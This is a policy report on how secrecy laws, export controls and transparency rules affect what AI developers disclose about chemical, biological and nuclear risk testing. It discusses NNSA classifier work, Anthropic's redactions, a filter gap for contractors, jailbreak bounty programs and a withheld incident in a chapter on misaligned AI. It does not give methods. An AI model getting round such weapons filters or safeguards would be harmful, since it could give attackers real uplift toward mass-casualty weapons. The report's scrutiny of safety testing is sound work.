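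Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, tests it on nuclear weapons questions without outside help and gets an answer that looks like part of a real weapon design. Nobody at the company has a security clearance, so nobody can tell whether the answer is correct or secret. Under the rules, new information within the definition is presumed classified until an official decides otherwise. It's unclear how that presumption fits with the Secretary's exclusive power over private information, so the developer would be wise to ask the department before showing the answer to anyone, including the AI Office.

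In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had worked without access to classified documents. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the First Amendment allows such a ban.

Most of a nuclear evaluation probably isn't Restricted Data. The rules presume that basic science and general descriptions of production processes are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and the details of critical production steps are secret. Officials must consider whether information is already widely known, whether it would help terrorists or another country, and whether publishing it would benefit public debate. They can't classify new information if they significantly doubt that it needs to be secret. They also can't use classification to hide mistakes, prevent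 embarrassment or restrain competition. An overall score would rarely qualify for classification, though a score on one narrowly described weapons task might.

Grades of a model's answers are harder to publish. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because doing so shows readers which claims to believe. A model's answers aren't quite open literature, but a weapons scientist who graded them publicly would create the same problem. The developer could instead hire physicists without clearances, but they might not know which answers were right.

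### Classified test results

Other classified information falls under Executive Order 13526, which applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A company that uses its own staff and money to test its model for biological weapons risk therefore doesn't produce classified information under the order, even if the results are alarming. Chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent of Restricted Data.

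This changes if a federal agency runs the test or supplies the questions. The order lets officials classify information about the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, so the agency could classify its questions, the model's answers and its own conclusions. A developer that brings in government experts may get a much better evaluation, but it gives up some control over what it can disclose.

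### Export controls

Export controls restrict what technical data a company can share with foreigners. The Commerce Department controls data on products with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls data on weapons. Emailing controlled data abroad counts as an export, and showing it to a foreign colleague in the United States can count as one too. Whether an export needs a license depends on the subject and the destination.

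The controls cover information that people need to develop, make or use a controlled item. That doesn't include a test score or a human baseline, but it might include a correct answer to a detailed weapons question, and the random samples in a Model Report could contain such an answer.

The Commerce Department's main rules don't cover unclassified information that someone has made available to the public without restriction. A developer might therefore need a license to send an answer to the AI Office in confidence, but not to post the same answer on its public website. The State Department's rules also exempt information in the public domain, but the department has maintained that companies need authorization to put controlled data there.

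The federal government can also restrict access to the model itself. In June 2026 it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. A developer under a similar ban would struggle to give the AI Office the access that the office can demand for its own tests.

### How the transparency rules give way

A developer in California or New York can redact what federal law forbids it to publish, and explaining the redaction with a statement such as "The Energy Department classified two results" would normally be harmless. The duty to retain the original is harder to meet, because a company can't store classified documents on its ordinary computers. If it has no approved facility, the agency that classified them will have to keep them.

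The EU Code's exception for national security laws clearly covers classified material, so a developer can redact it from its Model Report. The exception may also cover material restricted by an export rule, but only while the developer lacks a license, so a developer acting in good faith would apply for one.

A confidentiality agreement with a federal agency is a contract, not a national security law, so it wouldn't justify redacting the developer's own unclassified results. But the Code's separate requirement to include reports by outside evaluators is subject to existing confidentiality obligations. The developer might therefore have to tell the AI Office about a result while withholding the agency's report on it.

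### Who tests models for governments

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations, and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. These prompts let them check the classifier together, even though the NNSA couldn't share everything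 it knew and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' data.

Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, whereas real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. If there were 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 81 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag up to about 3.6% of harmless prompts in the long run. In real use, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

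The announcement therefore gives outsiders some information about the safeguard that they can check, but it doesn't reveal what the NNSA found in its year of red-teaming, such as how much Claude could help someone without the classifier.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks more broadly. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

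In late 2024, CAISI, under an earlier name, and its British counterpart published joint tests, including biology tests, of two named models. But in June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop issuing reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), arguing that published findings help other researchers and had exposed security flaws in Chinese models.

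The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November it still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

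The center still helps publish methods for testing models. Later that month it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In October, Scale AI released a chemistry risk test through a partnership with the center, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. Outsiders can learn how the center thinks people should test a model, but not how a particular model did in the center's own tests.

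The UK's AI Security Institute has had similar access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving testers from both governments a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, and details of the safeguards and their known vulnerabilities. In December 2025 the British institute published trends across the models it had tested, including in chemistry and biology. The White House can't order the institute to stop publishing, so the institute could become the better public source on American models, unless its agreements with developers or US agencies prevent it from publishing.

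### A nuclear evaluation of Heron

Suppose the NNSA spends six months testing Heron with questions based on Restricted Data. The agency tells the developer in an unclassified letter that Heron without safeguards gave "some useful help" and that the remaining risk is acceptable if the developer adds a filter. It also supplies a list of warning signs. The developer builds the filter, which catches 190 of 200 harmful test prompts, and runs its own test of Heron on nuclear topics using public textbooks.

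| | Public report | Model Report to the AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fact that the NNSA tested Heron, and for how long | Yes | Yes |
| The conclusions in the NNSA's letter | Yes, unless the agreement forbids it | Yes |
| The filter's results | Yes | Yes |
| The list of warning signs | No, because it would help people avoid the filter | Yes, unless the law restricts the list |
| Sample answers from the developer's own test | One harmless example | Five random samples, with a license if any needs one |
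| The NNSA's questions, Heron's graded answers and the classified assessment | No | No |

The developer can choose whether to publish most of the first column. Neither state requires more than a summary, so the developer could write "We worked with federal experts and found the nuclear risk acceptable." This would be true but would omit that Heron gave useful help without its safeguards. Federal law wouldn't require that omission, because the letter is unclassified, but a reader who saw the NNSA's name might easily assume the finding was left out because it was secret.

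Officials in Brussels would receive the letter's conclusions, the filter's results and the textbook test. They would know that the filter missed 10 prompts and that the NNSA considered a filter necessary. They still couldn't tell whether "some useful help" meant explaining a physics concept or solving a problem that had stopped real weapons programs.

The developer might not know either, since it would see only the letter if none of its staff had the right clearance. The Code requires the developer to justify its decision that the risk is acceptable, but on this point it could only report that the NNSA thought so.

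A US agency could choose to brief the Commission directly even though the developer couldn't, because the EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007. Restricted Data is harder to share because the Atomic Energy Act requires special arrangements for it. The Commission could also test Heron independently, but few people outside weapons programs could write good questions, and France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons.

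### Relying on a federal agency's word

California's Attorney General would have even less evidence than the AI Office. If he suspected the developer of misrepresenting the NNSA's findings and subpoenaed the company, he would get the letter but probably not the classified assessment. Some state security officials hold federal clearances, but a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see a particular file. The NNSA could choose to help, but California couldn't force it to.

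For nuclear weapons, this dependence is hard to avoid and partly reasonable. The NNSA knows far more about them than any AI company or state office, and it has a strong interest in stopping their spread. An unclassified sentence from its experts may be better evidence than a full set of scores from a test that amateurs wrote. But readers can give that sentence much weight only if the agency wrote it, said which version of the model it tested, and was free to report unfavorable results.

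That freedom is in doubt at CAISI. The Associated Press reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared CAISI's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be right, but outsiders can't check the findings for political pressure if they never see them.

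The administration has also kept its wider testing plans secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. If officials extended this arrangement to CBRN weapons, a developer might not learn its own model's results.

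The same order led to a voluntary framework for testing models before release, which the White House finished in August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which leaves out open-weight models, whose safeguards are easiest to remove. The White House still hadn't published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An official quoted by The Next Web said the administration wouldn't broadcast material just because it was unclassified. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that people can't easily contest decisions made inside a secretive intelligence agency.

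The Atomic Energy Act can justify withholding a weapon design, but it doesn't explain why CAISI stopped publishing reports on models, since CAISI could have removed the classified details and published the rest. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, has been more open. In November 2026 it published the general results of its tests of four chatbots, in which investigators used AI to plan "viable" attacks despite the safeguards (ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026)).

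## What have developers published and withheld so far?

Developers don't always say when they have withheld weapons information. Anthropic marks the passages it cuts from its risk reports, and in its February report the marked cuts on known chemical and biological weapons all concern safeguards. Anthropic and its competitors also leave out test questions and model answers without marking the omissions, because they publish summaries. The most serious weakness Anthropic has disclosed was missing from its first report because the company hadn't thought to check that area.

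### Anthropic's rules for redaction

Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that covers all its public models together and assesses the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) introduced Risk Reports in February, when it rewrote its voluntary safety framework.

Version 3.4 of that framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Section 3.5 gives four reasons for redacting a Risk Report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Legal obligations include contracts with other companies, export controls and national security rules. The list of reasons is open-ended. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) gave only two reasons: the danger of misuse and commercial sensitivity.

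California's SB 53 allows redactions only on listed grounds, which don't include contracts or privacy. Anthropic's policy would let it cut a passage to honor a confidentiality agreement with a business partner, but under SB 53 it would have to show that the passage was also a trade secret or fell under another listed ground. It's unclear whether SB 53's redaction clause covers Risk Reports. Anthropic writes separate documents to meet legal requirements that its policy doesn't cover, though it notes that the policy may satisfy some of them. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies either way.

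In its policy, Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version. This is stricter than SB 53, which could, in an extreme case, let a developer hide a redaction. Anthropic commits less firmly to giving reasons, saying only that it "aims" to provide a brief justification and that many will be very general.

The policy requires the company to give the final report, without any redactions, to at least 200 employees, and a version with as few redactions as possible to all staff with ordinary clearance. Neither state law requires this. Sharing the full report makes a dishonest redaction riskier, because any of those 200 people could compare the two versions and complain. They can complain anonymously and choose who receives the complaint. The policy also bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, but it doesn't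 let them publish the redacted text.

Anthropic also promises an outside review of some reports. The reviewer would see everything except what Anthropic is legally forbidden to share or must withhold to protect its legal rights, and would publish an opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable. The review is mandatory only if the report is both so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions and about a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

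That definition has nothing to do with weapons. If Anthropic blacked out most of a section on biological weapons while its models still couldn't automate AI research, the policy wouldn't require a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors, could still demand one, a power it has had since April 2026.

### Test results in the February report

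Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has one section on known chemical and biological weapons and another on novel ones. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it left out nuclear and radiological weapons because it believes knowledge speeds up work on them less than work on chemical and biological weapons, and that the main obstacle for people who want them is getting the materials.

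Most of the results are numbers with something to compare them to. The table gives some of them.

| Test | Result | Comparison | Model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-day trial of planning to acquire a biological weapon | 63%, plus or minus 13 points, with Claude's safeguards removed | 25% with internet alone | Claude Opus 4 |
| Virology questions with images | 48.3% | 22.1% for human experts | Claude Opus 4.6 |
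| Long virology task | 0.912 | Danger threshold of 0.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Creative biology questions about harmless agents | 0.603 | 0.14 for people with PhDs | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Virology trial with PhD-level experts | 5.6 critical failures on average | At least 1.8 to rule out the danger | Claude Opus 4.6 |

These figures let readers see that the planning trial couldn't show that the model was below Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards. People using Claude scored 2.53 times as high as people using the internet alone. The threshold was 2.8 times, which corresponds to a score of 70%, and the margin of error for the Claude group's score runs from 50% to 76%. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

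That trial also tested an outdated model, Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, its best model in February. It says it saves expensive trials for weaker models, where it still has to decide which safeguards they need, because every model at least as capable as Opus 4 gets the stronger ones anyway. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it leaves readers with no measured uplift for the model that could help an attacker most.

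The results for novel weapons were harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks and the lower threshold on all six. In one trial, some experts found examples of the model's work concerning, but no example concerned all of them. Other experts thought the model made research faster and broader but produced few original ideas and showed poor judgment. Anthropic concluded from these results that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give well-resourced groups substantial help with novel weapons, but conceded that it hadn't worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter. It rated the risk low, "with substantial uncertainty".

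These tables describe each kind of task but don't include any test questions, any of Claude's answers, or the number of participants in the planning trial. None of these omissions is marked as a redaction. A summary can leave such things out for good reasons, but a reader can't tell whether Anthropic considered publishing a harmless sample question and decided it was too dangerous, or never considered it.

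### What Anthropic marked as redacted

The section on known weapons has ten marked removals. In seven places, a footnote or repeated footnote mark indicates that Anthropic redacted "some content" for public safety. Anthropic also removed a whole subsection, including its heading, for the same reason. It gives no reason for the other two removals, an item in a list of recent changes to the safeguards and one of eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from Claude.

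All ten concern safeguards or ways around them. Some are in passages about how Anthropic vets customers who want to use its models without biological filters, how it searches criminal marketplaces for stolen access, and how effective known jailbreaks are. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum would withhold roughly the same kinds of information.

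Readers can learn very little from the redaction marks. "Some content" could mean a single number or several pages. Where Anthropic removed the subsection's heading, readers can't see even the topic. A bare reference to public safety gives the justification that SB 53 requires but not the character of the redaction. SB 53's redaction clause may not apply to this report, but Anthropic could probably have written "We removed a description of how we vet customers" without helping anyone cause harm.

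Anthropic was franker in the text it kept. It reported that hackers and outside testers had found jailbreaks, that it had fixed all but the most recent, and that the fixes had taken longer than it hoped. Readers could see that the filters could be bypassed, that repairs were slow, and that a gap was still open at publication. The text told attackers that some working method existed, which serious ones would probably assume anyway, but it didn't reveal the method.

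The report also describes the program that found some of these weaknesses. More than 100 hackers a month were trying to get the model to answer eight harmful biology questions, for rewards of up to $45,000. Anthropic knew of no public jailbreak that worked across the whole subject and left the model's abilities intact. Partly for that reason, it rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible".

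### The gap that Anthropic missed

The February report listed who could use Claude without the biological filters. A life sciences company had up to 10,000 exemptions, government users with security clearances could use a separate version, and a few hundred other people had exemptions.

About 50,000 more people had the same access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes the second Risk Report, published on 14 August. They were contractors who rated and wrote conversations to help train Claude. The filters didn't run on any of their traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the filters, until April 2026. In that time, they exchanged about 133 million messages with the models.

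The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off the blocking and kept the conversations out of the company's review systems, so nobody got an alert. Outside vendors hired the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that before April someone with bad intentions could probably have got such a job.

To check whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clear misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either a peaceful or a harmful purpose.

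This is fairly reassuring, but staff read only 92 conversations, and the search would have missed any dangerous exchange that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar gaps it hasn't found.

Anthropic published all this about four months after closing the gap, when attackers could no longer use it. The details were nearly harmless by then, and Anthropic hoped they would prompt other developers to check for the same mistake. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repairing a flaw before sharing the details more widely. Neither state's incident rules would have required the disclosure, because nobody had been hurt and no model had evaded control.

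Because of the delay, though, anyone relying on the first report between February and August wrongly believed that a few thousand vetted people had unfiltered access, or about 10,000 at most outside government. Anthropic now says its February assessment didn't consider the contractors' platforms, and it has changed its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". If California's Attorney General asked whether the original rating was misleading, Anthropic could point to the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic clearly seems to have acted in good faith, since it corrected itself publicly, but it is more debatable whether overlooking 50,000 people was reasonable.

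No redaction rule would have helped readers in February, because even employees with the full text would have seen the same incomplete list. To find what was missing, someone would have had to check the filters.

The August report describes a second failure on the same platforms. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to access models they weren't allowed to use. For about two weeks they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological filters blocking their requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that a weapons plot was unlikely and worries more that someone might have used the access to copy the model's abilities.

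Anthropic has also begun to report actual misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, includes biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic published case studies and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. Unlike laboratory tests, these cases show who tries to misuse Claude.

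### A threshold that moved

The August report rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to a Benzinga story on Webull. The risk rating for known weapons was one step higher than in February. The rating for novel weapons was unchanged, but Anthropic had redefined its threshold for them in between.

Until May 2026, a model would cross that threshold if it could "significantly help" the people Anthropic was worried about. It must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could do without one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the threat more closely.

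The change probably affected Anthropic's conclusion. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. The same finding might well have put them over the threshold under the old wording. Anthropic likewise wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. It called its decision that the model fell short of the threshold "much less clear" than for earlier models.

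Anthropic disclosed both the new wording and its doubts, but a reader who saw only "threshold not crossed" in two successive reports would assume that little had changed. The verdict also depends on a small number of people. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons, according to an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*.

There may be a case for the new threshold. AI speeds up nearly all intellectual work, so "significant help" could eventually describe any good model and would then no longer distinguish between them. thezvi considers models replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A group that already has experts could still benefit from a model that saves them years of work.

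The August report also estimates the risk from novel weapons, according to the same blogger's summary. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the three gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times higher at both ends, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

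The blogger thinks these estimates are too low. Anthropic cites evidence that some countries have secret weapons programs, so a 10% chance of an attempt seems odd for those countries, and there have been several accidental releases in the past. Critics can dispute the estimates because Anthropic published a probability for each step of its reasoning. An attacker can't learn how to carry out any of the steps from these numbers.

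### The incident removed in full

Anthropic redacted one incident entirely from the August report, an example of how its redaction policy works when the company cuts something important. The incident is in section 2.23.1.2, in the chapter on misaligned AI systems, so the redaction isn't evidence that the company hid a weapons result.

Readers learned that the incident mattered from an unusual review that Anthropic published with the report. The company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model rated the chapter candid overall but ranked the missing incident among the most informative about how well the company's models are aligned. It wrote that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account of the incident. Anthropic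 called the criticisms fair but released the report without one.

As the review acknowledged, a model is hardly an independent reviewer of the company that built it. But this model had read the account of the incident, which the public hadn't, and its criticism went against Anthropic's interests. If Anthropic followed its policy, at least 200 employees should also have been able to read the full text. Outsiders still can't tell from this whether the redaction was necessary, but they know which redaction to ask about. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on an earlier version of the February report that contained five passages missing from the public version, though those also concerned AI research, not weapons.

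The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report and didn't.

Other incidents may be missing from the report with no sign that they were left out. Anthropic describes the safety failures in the report as a "representative sample", thezvi notes, so it knows of more. Its promise to disclose each redaction doesn't cover those, because an incident that was never in the draft isn't a redaction. The same gap exists for summaries under the state laws.

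### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers report tests for weapons risk in quite different forms. The examples here from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI date from 2025 or earlier, before the state laws applied, so they show what the companies disclosed voluntarily.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives percentage scores on several biology tests, including private ones, and compares some of them with human experts' results. It describes the private tests but doesn't publish all the questions. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which meant applying stronger safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Because the card included both the scores and this classification, readers could see that OpenAI had been more cautious than the scores strictly required.

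OpenAI explained in its December 2024 system card for o1 that its nuclear weapons tests used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that this limited what it could assess. The explanation is useful because readers learn why the evidence is weak without seeing anything sensitive. OpenAI needs no legal ground for redaction here because it never had the missing information.

Google DeepMind relied more on words in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. It concluded that the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information about CBRN weapons, but generally not enough new or complete detail to significantly help attackers with low or moderate resources. The model therefore hadn't reached the company's critical capability level. This is more informative than "acceptable risk" because readers learn that some answers were usable, but "occasionally" could mean one answer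 in five or one in a hundred.

xAI took nearly the opposite approach in its August 2025 model card for Grok 4. It published scores on named benchmarks, among them the same virology test with images that Anthropic uses, together with human baselines. Named tests make models easier to compare, and outsiders can repeat the ones that are public. But public tests usually leave out the most dangerous questions.

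Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* combines public and private tests, but Meta did not publish the private questions. The report's main conclusion is that the model adds no frontier risks beyond those that other available models already pose, and Meta released the weights on that basis. Because Meta can't recall the weights, the private tests matter more here than they would for a closed model, but readers know less about them than about the public benchmarks.

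| | How CBRN results appear | What readers see of the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Scores, some with margins of error, and a verdict | Type of task |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Scores and a precautionary verdict | Type of task; private questions withheld |
| Google DeepMind, November 2025 | Mostly a verdict in words | General description |
| Meta, Code World Model | A verdict relative to other models | Named public tests; private ones by type |
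| xAI, August 2025 | Scores | Named benchmarks |

Of these, only Anthropic's report uses marked redactions extensively, and the marks cite "public safety considerations" rather than a section of any law. This doesn't mean that Anthropic withholds the most, because a company that publishes only a short verdict has nothing to redact. Anthropic's report contains ten redactions but discloses far more about its safeguards than a typical system card does.

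### Grading the frameworks

Frameworks are easier to compare systematically than system cards because they all cover roughly the same topics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, graded twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The study marked one company down for outlining its biological and chemical risk model too vaguely.

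The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or name the capabilities at which they would pause development.

The study graded companies' written policies, not whether the companies followed them or how good their weapons tests were. Some of the policies have since changed. Anthropic rewrote its own two months later, and its August estimates for novel weapons are much closer to the kind of risk model the graders wanted.

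Secrecy about weapons can't explain most of the low scores. A tolerable level of risk is a number that a company chooses, and an attacker couldn't build anything with it. By the study's calculation, a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in the other companies' published frameworks. Even the top scorer could therefore have gained 17 points by publishing only the kinds of information that a competitor had already judged safe to release.

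## Can outsiders judge an assessment with details missing?

Outsiders can judge much of a weapons risk assessment without seeing anything dangerous, as long as the developer explains how it ran its tests. They mostly need mundane facts, such as how many questions a test had and who graded the answers. In 2025, even the more open developers left many of these out. When a detail is dangerous, readers have to rely on a reviewer who has seen it. Reviewers with such access found mistakes in 2026, but the companies kept some control over what the reviewers could publish.

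### What a reader needs

The reporting standard STREAM sets out what readers need to know about a chemical or biological benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule). McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so about 23 apply to a typical test. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting only its stated minimum.

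The table applies the six groups to the intermediate version of the report on Heron, the invented model from earlier sections.

| Group | What Heron's report gives | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to a threat | The type of task | The kind of attacker, a sample question, and the score that would rule out danger |
| How the test works | 120 short-answer questions | Who wrote and graded them, and how often graders agreed |
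| Drawing out ability | 300 hours of work on a version without safeguards | The methods |
| Performance | 65%, up from 45% before that work | The margin of error and the number of test runs |
| Comparison | 60% for specialists, 30% for novices | Who these people were and how hard they tried |
| Interpretation | Nothing | The conclusion, and what would have changed it |

Very little in the last column would help an attacker, apart from the methods and perhaps the sample question.

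STREAM also asks developers to say which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before the test. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level troubleshooting, because science undergraduates reach 60% on the same questions. A higher score would only mean that the developer had to test further. If Heron's developer had made that commitment, it couldn't have presented a score of 65% as reassuring.

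Developers don't lose points for leaving sensitive details out of a report if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

An outsider's statement could be very informative without revealing any of the test questions. For example, a biologist who had read all 120 of Heron's questions could report that a third had little to do with weapons. A statement that the biologist had received the questions and found them "appropriate" would add almost nothing, so readers should look for what the outsider checked and concluded.

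STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a useless one. The first version also covers only benchmarks. This is a serious limit because outsiders find the tests it leaves out, uplift trials and red-teaming, harder to interpret. In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that benchmarks were the only biological risk tests whose published results outsiders could clearly interpret. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

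### How three published reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Two of the three researchers scored most tests separately, then all three settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

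Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight and partly met another eight. No single test met that many. Anthropic's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. All three reports came out before the STREAM standard, so the scores reflect ordinary practice rather than a refusal to follow it.

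Missing details sometimes changed what the results seemed to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it, but readers of the report had no warning that the easier version might hide an improvement.

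Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Still, knowing that the model performs about as well as experts gives a very different impression of the danger than knowing only that it outperforms earlier Gemini models.

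Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps towards making them. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan. With so few questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's ability, and stating what result would have proved the conclusion wrong. The need for secrecy can explain only some of these omissions. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the detailed methods within trusted networks, and a sample question may need redactions, but stating what result would have proved the conclusion wrong doesn't help an attacker.

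### The finding on Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. The second conclusion matters most for Mythos 5.1, because vetted customers can use it with looser safeguards on biology.

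Later that month MCNAIR published a review of the second conclusion. It used only public evidence and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the threshold, but thought the evidence was too limited to support using the same approach for stronger models.

Anthropic relied mainly on people who had worked with the model. They found that it lacked strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and a good sense of when its own advice was reliable. MCNAIR estimated that some of these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A group that small can easily miss a dangerous ability. If one expert in four would notice it, the chance that three experts would all miss it is about 42%, compared with about 6% for ten.

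MCNAIR also suspected that one automated test of biological sequence design underestimated the model's ability. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a powerful chip and a million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). The tokens cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices, and MCNAIR estimated that a suitable scientist would be paid $150 to $250 an hour. It estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. MCNAIR wanted Anthropic to raise the model's budget, show how the score changed with the budget, or explain the limit. A graph of scores against budgets would be about as safe to publish as the score itself.

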